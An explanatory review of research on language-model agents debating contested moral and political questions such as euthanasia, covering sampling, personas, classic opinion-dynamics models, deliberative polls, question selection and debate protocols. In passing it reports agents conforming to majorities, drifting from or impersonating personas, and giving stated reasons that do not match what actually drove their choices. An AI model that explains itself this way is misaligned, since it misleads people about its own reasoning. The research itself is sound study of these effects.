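# Opinion change among language model agents debating contested political and moral questions

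## Language model agents that discuss opinions: the background

Since about 2023, researchers have been having several AI chat systems discuss a political or moral question and comparing the answers they give before and after. Each participant is an agent, meaning a language model with instructions, a memory of the conversation and sometimes a character to play. Informed people disagree about these contested questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, because their values differ. The work draws on the older traditions of modelling opinion change mathematically and surveying citizens before and after they deliberate.

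### From next-word prediction to an agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a computer draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The text that the model works from at any moment is its context, and a prompt is text that someone adds to the context to get the model to do something. Developers also train models on large numbers of questions and instructions with suitable responses, which makes a model likely to continue a question with an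 answer.

One setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest words. The model computes a raw score *g* for every candidate, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, give for their own agents:

P(word) = exp(*g*(word)/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(*g*/τ) over all candidate words

Here τ is the temperature. Suppose the four words above were the only candidates and had the probabilities given at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" would rise from 0.44 to 0.58 and that of "that" would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 2, "all" would fall to 0.35 and "that" would rise to 0.15. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable word. Jiang and colleagues ran their agents at that limit, while Chuang, Goyal and colleagues used 0.7 in *Simulating Opinion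 Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023). At 0.7, the same agent can give two different answers to the same question solely because the program picks words at random.

Turning a model into an agent takes additional text and a program that passes messages between agents. The researcher writes a system prompt, an instruction that the software silently places before anything a user types, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The system prompt usually contains the persona, or character description. Chuang and colleagues gave each agent a name, political leaning, age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation, along with a starting opinion in words, such as "Initial Belief: Neutral". *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), published three years later, uses a more forceful system message that begins "You hold the following perspective on this topic" and orders the agent to keep to that viewpoint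 in both the survey and the discussion. Such an instruction may well suppress the opinion change that a study sets out to measure.

An agent's memory is also text. The program adds each message the agent has written or read to the model's context, or keeps a running summary of them. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout. So an agent that "changes its mind" in one of these studies has not learned anything lasting. The same model is continuing a longer document, and deleting the conversation restores the exact starting conditions.

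### A short run on euthanasia

This invented example is a small version of the procedure that Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used with human volunteers in *DEBATE*. The volunteers rated a statement privately, discussed it for three rounds, then rated it privately again. The statement here is "Euthanasia should be legal", and the scale runs from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), with no midpoint.

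The researcher writes two personas. Margaret is 67, a retired hospice nurse and a churchgoer, and she opposes legalisation. Daniel is 41, an engineer whose father died slowly of a nerve disease, and he supports it. The same model can play both. The program sends the model each persona separately, along with the statement and the scale, and gets back a 2 for Margaret and a 5 for Daniel.

Next the program requests Margaret's opening message, which argues that patients who feel they are a burden will come under pressure to die. The program copies this message into Daniel's context and requests a reply, which proposes a waiting period and a second doctor's signature. The agents alternate until each has written three messages. In her last message, Margaret grants that safeguards would address part of her worry but still argues against changing the law. The program then asks each agent the survey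 question again, with the whole conversation in the context. Margaret answers 4 and Daniel 5. The experiment takes ten calls to the model, six for messages and four for ratings.

Margaret's opinion shift, the difference between her answers on the same instrument before and after the conversation, is +2. It is also a switch, because she moved from the disagreeing half of the scale to the agreeing half. Daniel's shift is zero. Margaret's public view, what she told Daniel, was still against legalisation in her final message, but her private view, what she answered outside the conversation, was now in favour. Someone who read only the transcript would therefore have recorded no switch.

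### What a stated view leaves open

Margaret's 2 and her 4 are more carefully described as stated views than as beliefs about whether euthanasia should be legal. A stated view is the position an agent reports or argues, whether or not it reflects an inner belief. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) similarly uses "endorsement" for an output that presents a claim as true, without assuming the intentions or knowledge that go with human assertion.

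The case for caution goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which describes a game of twenty questions in which a chat system claims to have thought of an object. When the human player gives up, the system names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it never had one in mind. Margaret's 2 could likewise be one of several numbers that suit a churchgoing hospice nurse, with no opinion behind it that existed before the question was asked.

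Shanahan and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to attribute literal beliefs to the system, though it can play a character who has them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. They argue that models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training refines one of these, the helpful Assistant that users meet. On this view, talking about a character's beliefs makes as much sense as talking about the beliefs of someone in a novel. This matters for Margaret because the model also has a default view, the position it gives with no persona and no assigned side, and that view could differ greatly from hers.

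Philosophers disagree about how far to attribute beliefs to language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" and attributes them to the individual conversation thread, not the underlying model. If he is right, an agent called Margaret is a different holder of opinions in each run.

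Part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, including medical screening, where the issue was whether a patient had kidney disease. They then tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the others. For highly capable models it predicted them well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index of correct ranking where 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that a strong model's answers are consistent in the way a believer's would be. But every case concerned a matter of fact, whereas a model's rating of euthanasia does not estimate the probability of anything.

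*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examines choices that are closer to contested questions. Models chose between pairs of options with no single correct choice, such as two policies that traded safety against ease of implementation. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute that the models said had mattered most to them matched the one identified by the statistical model only 61% of the time. The statistical model is a reconstruction and could be wrong in places. Still, if Margaret said that the waiting period had persuaded her, a researcher should treat her explanation as another stated view and look for the cause by other means.

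### Studying models and standing in for people

People run these experiments for two purposes that are easy to confuse. (There is also a separate literature in which agents debate problems with known answers, in order to get more of them right.)

Some researchers want to learn how language models behave when they interact with each other. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had agents debate and vote on draft constitutions, and reports that the Hegemon, an agent assigned to oppose the others, produced text agreeing with them instead. This result matters to anyone who plans to let agents negotiate or deliberate, whether or not people ever behave the same way.

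Others want agents to stand in for people, as a cheap preview of how a real public would argue and what it would conclude. This is called simulated deliberation, and it has to meet a much stricter standard. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) name two conditions in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. The personas should reproduce how opinions are distributed across the groups in a population, and the agents should respond to one another, so that the exchange shapes what they conclude. For this purpose, Margaret's move from 2 to 4 is a success only if people like her tend to make it. Researchers need records of human discussion to check this, because running more agents can't show what people do. Chuang and colleagues gathered such records for *DEBATE* from 2,788 people in 697 groups of four.

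A study can provide good evidence about language model agents but poor evidence about people. For example, if agents' opinions converge in run after run, that is sound evidence of how the agents behave, but it does not establish whether discussion brings citizens' opinions closer together.

### Opinion change as arithmetic

Researchers simulated opinion change long before language models existed. The classic approach represents each person's opinion as a number and conversation as a rule for updating it. Under the best-known rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot formalised in 1974, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own.

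new opinion of person *i* = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where person *i*'s weights are never negative and add up to 1

Margaret again starts at 2 and Daniel at 5. Margaret gives her own opinion a weight of 0.7 and Daniel's 0.3, while Daniel, who is more stubborn, gives his own 0.9 and hers 0.1. After one round she is at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, and he is at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. After the second, she is at 3.44 and he is at 4.52. The gap shrinks by 40% each round, and both opinions approach 4.25, much nearer to where Daniel began. DeGroot's general result, as Jiang and colleagues summarise it, is that repeated averaging brings a whole network to consensus under mild conditions.

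Real groups often fail to reach consensus, and later models allow for this. In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model, each person has a fixed private opinion that continues to influence the one they express. If Margaret and Daniel each give equal weight to their own initial, private opinion and the other's latest statement, they settle at 3 and 4, closer than before but still on opposite sides. In bounded-confidence models, people average only with those whose opinions are within a set distance of their own, so groups that start far apart never merge.

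These models are transparent, and one can prove theorems about them, but they leave out what people say. An argument about patients who feel they are a burden and an argument about a second signature would each enter the equation as a number and a weight. Chuang and colleagues proposed language model agents in 2023 to address this. The agents exchange sentences, and the language model replaces the hand-written updating rule. Researchers therefore no longer set how far one agent's opinion moves towards another's. That now depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt, so they have to measure it by experiment.

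### Deliberative polls

The human counterpart of the euthanasia run is the deliberative poll, a design associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. It is meant to measure what people would think after time, balanced information and discussion with people unlike themselves, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now, often on matters they have barely considered. The organisers survey a cross-section of the public, give participants study materials that cover the competing arguments, bring them together for discussion, and then ask the survey questions again. A Korean poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors had a three-day session with expert presentations, question periods and moderators. Jang and colleagues later re-ran this poll with agents.

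Most agent studies copy the basic design of deliberative polls, with a survey before and after a discussion. Agents appeal to researchers partly because deliberation among people is expensive, and few governments can afford to hold one on every question. Deliberative polls also lack correct answers against which to judge the results. Their defenders instead argue from the process, saying that views people form after hearing balanced information and each other's reasons deserve more weight than unconsidered views. This argument holds only if the information and reasons shaped the views, which is unsafe to assume with agents.

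### The trouble with a changed answer

Margaret's answer of 4 on the second survey has several possible explanations. Daniel's case for safeguards may have persuaded her, or she may have shifted merely because another agent disagreed, regardless of its reasons. Her own three messages, including one that made a concession, were also in the context and may have influenced her answer. She may have drifted from her persona toward the model's default view, since Shanahan and colleagues point out that a conversation can extend or overwrite the brief description a character starts from. Her answer might also have changed without any discussion. When Jang and colleagues gave their main model's agents the same survey twice with no discussion in between, 16% of the answers changed.

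A peer effect is the part of an opinion shift that occurs because the agent read what other agents wrote. Comparing an agent's opinions before and after a discussion cannot separate this effect from the other causes of the shift.

On a factual problem, researchers can put off asking why an agent changed its answer, because they can check whether the new answer is right. If an agent first gives 17 × 24 as 398 and gives 408 after some discussion, the answer has improved, whatever the cause. Opinions on euthanasia can't be checked this way. Nobody can establish that Margaret's move from 2 to 4 corrected an error, and the record looks the same whether a good argument, a tendency to agree or random variation produced the change.

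## Choosing the questions: contested and factual topics compared

The first studies of debate between agents used problems like 17 × 24, where researchers could mark every answer right or wrong. Several methods from those studies require an answer key, so researchers who study opinions need to know which of their questions have one.

### Debate on problems with known answers

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had three copies of ChatGPT answer a question independently. They then showed each copy the other two responses and asked it for an updated answer, usually for two rounds. One example asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225. Another worked out that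 there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first agent changed its answer to 560 and then to 595, which is correct.

Du and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy from 67% for a single agent to 82% on arithmetic, and from 77% to 85% on school mathematics. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers, scored 69% and 81%. Debate clearly beat voting on arithmetic, but its four-point lead on school mathematics was within the margin of error.

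*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five agents, and voting did better on average. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8%, and a vote with no debate 76.9%. On Llama3.1-8B, the same three figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate beat voting in some cases. On medical exam questions, for example, a group with personas such as a doctor and a psychologist scored 84% after debating and 82% by voting. But most of the benefit that people had credited to debate came from asking several agents instead of one.

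Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and picks its next answer with probabilities proportional to the tallies. Each answer it reads adds one to the matching tally. Suppose an agent's tallies are 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so it has a 60% chance of being right. It reads five answers, each also with a 60% chance of being right. On average three of them are right, which takes the tallies to 9 and 6, and 9 out of 15 is still 60%. A particular debate can go well or badly, but the expected chance of being right never changes. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)

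The agents in this model count answers and ignore reasons, which is a strong assumption. If good arguments won agents over more often than bad ones, debate would raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues imitated such an advantage by freezing any agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which required the answer key. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%.

### Agents that moved towards the scientific consensus

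The 2023 simulations of opinion change by Chuang and colleagues used topics with known answers. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 discussed 15 topics from science, history and common sense, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Each topic had a true and a false wording. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a short post and another reacted to it, and a separate model scored the reaction from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The agents' opinions were evenly spread at the start, with an average of zero, and ended at an average of −1.33 on the false claims and +0.52 on the true ones.

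Opinions mostly moved towards the truth whatever views the agents started with. Ten agents who all began by strongly agreeing that warming is a hoax finished at −1.3. The exception came when the statement was true, where ten agents who all began by strongly denying that warming is real moved only from −2 to −1.2, so as a group they still denied it. Opinions also tended towards the truth when agents answered repeatedly without contact, which suggests that much of the movement came from the model rather than the conversation.

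Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to show confirmation bias by believing only information that supported their existing views. The groups ended up fragmented. The spread of their opinions, measured by standard deviation, was 1.24 on false claims and 1.52 on true ones, compared with 0.60 and 0.66 without the instruction. But the spread had been 1.49 at the start, so the instruction mostly preserved disagreement that the researchers had written into the personas and added little.

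These results cover models from 2023 and questions with right answers. Chuang and colleagues listed their choice of topics as a limitation. Agents also drift on subjective topics, where nobody can describe the movement as a return to the facts.

### What researchers lose without an answer key

When questions have an answer key, a researcher can classify each changed answer as a correction, a new error or a move from one wrong answer to another. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) does this for five GPT-4o agents, which disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 exam questions. Margaret's switch on euthanasia can't be classified this way because that question has no answer key.

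Keeping an answer is just as hard to judge. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 opinion questions and found that agents finished on the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. On exam questions, one could check how many of those agents had kept a wrong answer. On opinion questions, the figure is equally consistent with agents considering the objections and rejecting them, or ignoring them. Qian therefore reports whether positions changed, without claiming whether they should have.

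Agreement among agents also loses its value as evidence on contested questions. Voting works on factual problems because errors tend to scatter while the right answer gets the most votes. If each of five independent agents has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101 agents this rises to about 98%. If a model answers "yes" to a question about euthanasia 60% of the time, then by the same arithmetic 101 copies will almost always return a majority for "yes", but the vote shows only which answer the model tends to give.

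Public opinion is a poor substitute for an answer key because publics disagree with one another. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared a model's answers with surveys from many countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that option a probability of 1.35%. Such comparisons are useful for showing whose opinions a model resembles, but they cannot show whether its opinions are right.

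### A test for sorting questions

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) define an issue as a question with two possible responses that are "a matter of opinion", neither objectively right or wrong. The definition is sound but hard to apply, because many questions combine facts and values. A more practical test is to imagine that everyone who disagrees about the question is well informed and accepts the same facts. The question is factual if their disagreement would disappear, contested if most of it would remain, and mixed if it would shrink a good deal without disappearing.

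| Question | If everyone accepted the same facts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Can the position of the planets at birth influence personality? | Nothing would be left to argue about | Factual |
| Are human activities the main cause of recent global warming? | Nothing would be left to argue about, even where belief now follows party lines | Factual |
| Is gun violence a very serious problem? | People would agree on the number of deaths but not on how many make a problem "very serious" | Mixed |
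| Can euthanasia be justified? | Most of the dispute over suffering, autonomy and the value of life would remain | Contested |
| Should a bystander divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | All of the dispute would remain, since the scenario already states the facts | Contested |

Picking topics that people disagree about isn't enough, as the astrology question shows. That question and "Euthanasia can be justified" both come from DEBATE, for which Chuang and colleagues chose statements that divided Americans in surveys. A group of agents that comes to reject astrology may be moving toward the factually correct answer, as the 2023 agents did with climate conspiracies, but that wouldn't explain why a group comes to accept euthanasia. Averaging the results for both topics would hide this difference.

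Questions that mix facts and values are the most awkward, because an agent could change its answer after learning a statistic or after changing its priorities. Researchers can split such a question, asking separately whether gun deaths have risen and whether reducing them should come before other goals. They can also put the figures in the prompt, so that every agent starts from the same facts.

Small changes in wording can also change how much a question depends on facts. "Euthanasia should be legal" has more factual content than "Euthanasia can be justified", because whether it should be legal depends partly on whether safeguards prevent abuse. A researcher could stipulate that they do, as the trolley case stipulates who will die, but the question would then be less like the one voters face.

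### Questions that divide people but not models

A question can pass this test and still be useless for an experiment if the model almost always takes the same side. Triedman and Shmatikov asked models about 107 disputed issues without giving them any arguments. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. On 21 issues, including employer vaccine mandates and whether golf is a sport, every model they tested on the full set was this consistent, though different models sometimes took different sides. Copies of such a model will agree from the start unless they are given different personas or assigned opposing sides.

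Refusals can also make opinion change harder to measure. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83% of the time, but it refused far less often on contentious topics when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Researchers who compare answers before and after a discussion could therefore mistake the end of a refusal for a change of view.

Models' answers to some questions also depend on the wording. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 subjective questions and asked four models each question five times, then again in different words. They discarded every question that any model answered inconsistently when it was reworded, which left 145. This filter makes it less likely that a model later switches its answer only because of the wording. It probably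 also removes the questions on which the models were closest to undecided, where discussion may have the most effect. A study that uses the filter should report how many questions it removed, and ideally include some of them in the debates anyway.

### Where the questions come from

Opinion surveys are the most common source of questions. GlobalOpinionQA, compiled by Durmus and colleagues, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. It includes human answers by country, and its fixed options make it easy to detect when an agent changes its answer. But the survey organisations wrote the questions for people. Some ask about personal experience, such as recent travel abroad, and others refer to "your country", which an agent without a persona does not have.

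Qian had three language models label the questions and kept those that at least two classed as opinion questions. He then removed any whose answer depended on an unnamed country or government. That left 60 questions, and he drew 50 of them at random before running any debates.

Researchers can also adapt Pew and World Values Survey items directly. For DEBATE, Chuang and colleagues rewrote the items as plain statements and chose those on which Americans were most divided. Choosing divisive items suits a study of discussion within one country, because groups of strangers are then likely to disagree from the start.

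The issues in MILLSTONE come from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that provides human-written arguments, with citations, for both sides of each issue. Survey items come without arguments, so ProCon is the best choice for anyone who wants to control which arguments the agents read. However, its issues are American and range from abortion to fighting in hockey, so they still need sorting.

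Many researchers take moral questions from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers vote on who was at fault. These dilemmas have the messy detail of real life, and each comes with many human verdicts. But only one party tells the story, the voters are a self-selected group, and the thread and its verdict may be in a model's training data.

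Written scenarios give researchers more control. Carro and colleagues took 200 from the MoralChoice collection and 50 from MoCa, which draws on cognitive science experiments. MoralChoice deliberately includes both easy and ambiguous cases, so a researcher who wants only contested questions has to remove the easy ones.

Several questions on one theme may test little more than a single question would. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) used 18 topics from two unrelated clusters of opinion. It reports that giving an agent a real person's opinion on one topic brought the agent's answers closer to that person's on neighbouring topics, but not on distant ones. Ten questions about gun control therefore probably provide much less information than ten questions on different subjects.

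### Contested and factual questions in one experiment

The studies so far used different models, prompts and group sizes, so comparing a factual result from one with a contested result from another proves little. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran both kinds of question through the same procedure. Their benchmark, MAD Bench, has 2,400 questions, divided equally between knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The 700 without one are 220 moral trade-offs, 100 public policy questions, 200 items built on persuasive arguments and 180 borderline requests for help. One moral trade-off asks whether a school should stream pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the top and bottom groups.

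A reference answer in MAD Bench can be a fact, a behaviour that the designers wanted, such as refusing a harmful request, or a moral judgement. Claude Opus 5 wrote and labelled the 80 questions on "clear moral norms", and there is no record of independent people checking the labels. The same model wrote the moral trade-off and policy questions, so their status as contested also depends on the instructions it received.

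In each run, Batra and colleagues had three copies of one small model answer questions independently and then debate for three rounds. In a matched control, the same agents answered the same questions for the same number of turns without seeing each other's messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, debate raised the share of unanimous groups, relative to the control, by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy. The rise was 20 points on disciplinary reasoning (harder exam and mathematics problems) and 18 on the persuasion items. It was close to zero on clear moral norms, where the agents already agreed.

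The study has fewer independent cases than questions. The 220 moral trade-offs are variations on 51 scenarios, and the 100 policy questions are variations on 25. A variant might multiply the quantities by ten or add that the public is watching. If all variants of a scenario behaved alike, the margin of error would be roughly 20 points either way for the policy questions and about 13 for the moral trade-offs. Both increases would still be clearly above zero, but the difference between 37 and 34 could easily be due to chance. Batra and colleagues advise keeping variants together in statistical resampling, but they resampled individual questions to calculate the intervals for their main results, which could make those intervals too narrow.

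The factual results need even more careful reading. Debate raised accuracy on disciplinary reasoning by 15 points over a vote on the initial answers, but not on any other type of question. Yet accuracy across the whole knowledge part rose by only 1.1 points, from 87.8% to 88.9%. The main accuracy analysis excludes questions that require numerical answers, which leaves at most 224 of the 310 disciplinary reasoning questions. If the analysis included all 224 and every other eligible knowledge question, accuracy on those other questions would have had to fall by nearly seven points on average.

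The 15 points may instead include questions where an agent's first answer was unreadable. Such answers count as wrong in the initial vote, and Batra and colleagues warn that including them inflates the overall gain to about three points. They do not report how many questions remain in each category after exclusions, so the 15-point figure is best set aside. The verifiable knowledge category is even smaller, with 60 questions. The finding that 100% of answer changes there were settled before the agent wrote any reasoning is based only on the questions where an agent changed its answer.

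The pooled results are more reliable, and they agree with Choi and colleagues. Across all the questions that Batra and colleagues could score, debate improved on the initial vote by 1.2 points for both Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 for Llama, though the Llama gain could be zero. Groups also became unanimous on a wrong answer more often than in the control, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. So even on questions with an answer key, more agreement came with more shared error. The moral trade-offs have no answer key, so nobody can divide the 37 points into good and bad agreement.

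Unanimity can increase only where agents start out disagreeing, and they may have disagreed more on the moral trade-offs. The larger increases therefore don't show that agents are easier to persuade on moral and political questions than on factual ones. In a longer experiment on 600 questions of all kinds, 94% to 99% of the groups that started out divided were unanimous by the twelfth round, compared with about 36% in the control. A fair test would compare factual and contested questions on which the three agents started with the same two-to-one split.

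## Setting up the agents and the rules of discussion

After choosing the questions, a researcher must decide who the agents are, what each one reads, what goal to give them and when they stop. These choices can matter as much as the question. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found that GPT-4.1 almost never revised its verdict when two agents replied simultaneously, but readily adopted the other agent's verdict when replying second.

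### Persona or no persona

An agent without a persona argues from the model's default view, which is useful for studying the model itself. Many researchers instead add personas to make copies of the same model disagree.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used four models to simulate debates between personas over 131 relationship disputes from Reddit. Human annotators had split evenly on whether the poster or the other party was in the wrong in each dispute. The researchers drew 500 personas at random, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The agents first rated each dispute alone, from 1 (blame the poster) to 5 (blame the others). The researchers then paired personas whose ratings conflicted, ten pairs per dispute, and had them argue for up to five turns. Each agent gave a new rating after each of its turns, and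 the debate ended early if the ratings converged.

Political ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. Personas low in openness or agreeableness reached agreement less often, but when they did, the other side more often agreed to their original answer.

The persona descriptions explain some of this. The text for high openness includes liberal views and the text for low openness includes conservative ones, so the comparison mixes personality with politics. The low-agreeableness text begins "You are a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness", so an agent that refuses to concede after reading it is following its instructions.

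Personas also lowered GPT-4o's average rating and raised those of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona, higher than in any of its persona groups. Its average also depended on its role. It was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when the prompt had it imagine being the author, and 1.82 when it imagined being the author's opponent. A study that uses personas therefore needs some runs without them, and should state whether the agents judge a conflict or take part in it.

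Agents can also drift from their assigned personas during the discussion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, put GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with different nationalities into groups of five to discuss questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They told some groups to collaborate and others to defend their own perspectives and counter opposing arguments. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. Agents told to defend their perspectives moved further from their original opinions than those told to collaborate.

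| | Told to defend their views | Told to collaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written as a different nationality | 3.12% | 0.26% |
| Final answers found neither in the first private answers nor in the discussion | 15.59% | 8.85% |
| Agents that changed their answer although all five had agreed at the start | 29% | 15% |
| Lone dissenters that changed their answer | 53% | 44% |

In a debate over whether Ukraine should join the European Union, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent". The group had no French agent, but the summary of the debate listed one. Baltaji and colleagues found that such slips mostly occurred when the previous message had mentioned a nationality not represented in the group, which suggests that the recent conversation influenced the agents more than the original instruction did.

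Some of these changes may be random, but random variation should affect both kinds of group, so the gap between the columns is better evidence than either column alone. The model is also several generations old. Researchers using newer ones should still search their transcripts for agents that speak as someone else. (Whether personas resemble the populations they represent is a separate problem.)

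### How agents get their starting views

A researcher can let each persona produce its own starting view or assign one. Liu and colleagues let the personas produce their own and then selected pairs that disagreed. This gives each pair something to debate. But if a model's ratings vary at random, some pairs will qualify only because of an unusual first rating, and those pairs will tend to move closer when they answer again, whatever they read in between.

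Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, assigned the views instead. They placed 25 agents on a seven-point scale, with four at each of the six non-neutral points and one at neutral, so neither side began ahead. They told about half the agents to give more weight to information that supported their beliefs, and balanced the views within that half as well so that these agents wouldn't all be on one side. They also gave the agents a range of occupations, such as nurse and accountant, without tying any occupation to a position.

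But assigned views do not last. Some of the agents in this study saw only their own previous text, but the variance of their views (the average squared distance from the group's mean) still fell from 0.573 in round 1 to 0.315 in round 2. Repeating the starting position in every prompt might prevent this, though it could also suppress the changes the researcher wants to observe.

Starting with an even split of opinions doesn't make a balanced outcome likely either. Under DeGroot's averaging rule, the final consensus depends on the starting opinions. But in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually reached a consensus that depended little on their starting opinions and much more on the subject and the model's own bias. Researchers can test how much the starting opinions matter by running the same question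 from several starting splits.

### One model or several

Using one model for every agent makes an experiment easier to interpret, because differences between agents come only from their instructions and chance. It also limits what agents can add to each other's views. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), deliberation among three copies of one model was no more accurate than pooling that model's independent answers.

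The case for mixing models is stronger on contested questions. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) compared policy discussions in which one model represented every value perspective, such as security or pragmatism, with discussions in which a different model represented each one. With different models, the concentration of agents' first choices on the same option fell by 25 percentage points in a child welfare scenario and 23 in a housing scenario. But an agent's choice may then reflect its model's preferences as much as its assigned perspective. Rotating the models among the perspectives would help separate these influences.

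*The Deliberative Deficit* is more sceptical, on the grounds that models trained on overlapping text start from much more similar positions than randomly selected people do. Mixing models also does not seem to make agents less likely to conform. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten that combined two small models conformed about as much on factual tasks as teams using only one. The benefit of a mixed group is therefore probably a wider range of starting views, which researchers can measure before the discussion begins.

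### Group size

Enlarging a group usually changes both how many messages an agent reads at once and how often each pair of agents meets. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) changed the size of meetings while keeping the number of times each pair met the same. They gave six agents fixed sides and human-written arguments on a debate motion. One schedule arranged the agents into meetings of three, and another merged some of these into meetings of five. At each meeting, each agent read the others' arguments, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "support" over "oppose".

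Across six small models, the larger meetings moved average support by 1.72 percentage points towards the side that most of the five members had started on. Reshuffling who met in groups of three didn't move support in a consistent direction. Four peers had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two. Gu and colleagues measured a single response to fixed arguments, so their experiment doesn't show whether the shift would grow over a longer conversation.

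Group size seems to matter less when groups are already large. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that conformity stayed between 55% and 65% for groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents. But the prompt gave the dissenting agents the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in", which may have determined the rate regardless of group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority's influence stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the model's own bias towards one option tended to weaken.

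For most experiments, the number of agents should depend on the research question. Two agents make it easiest to trace who influenced whom, three are the fewest that can form a majority, and a study of lone dissenters needs at least four or five.

### Simultaneous and sequential replies

In a simultaneous protocol, all agents answer at once and see each other's messages only in the next round. In a sequential protocol, they take turns, and later speakers read the earlier speakers' messages before answering. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the two protocols using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and gave the models no personas.

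The debates used 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", chosen from 3,272 because commenters disagreed most about them. All the posts were from the first three months of 2025, so they were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. For each post, every agent gave one of five verdicts: the author was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed. The agents explained their verdicts in up to two paragraphs. Each debate ended when the agents agreed or after four rounds.

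In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66% of the dilemmas, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini on 54%. GPT-4.1 rarely revised its first verdict, doing so on 3.1% of all dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs on 28% to 41%. Even among the 464 dilemmas on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini first disagreed, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only six times.

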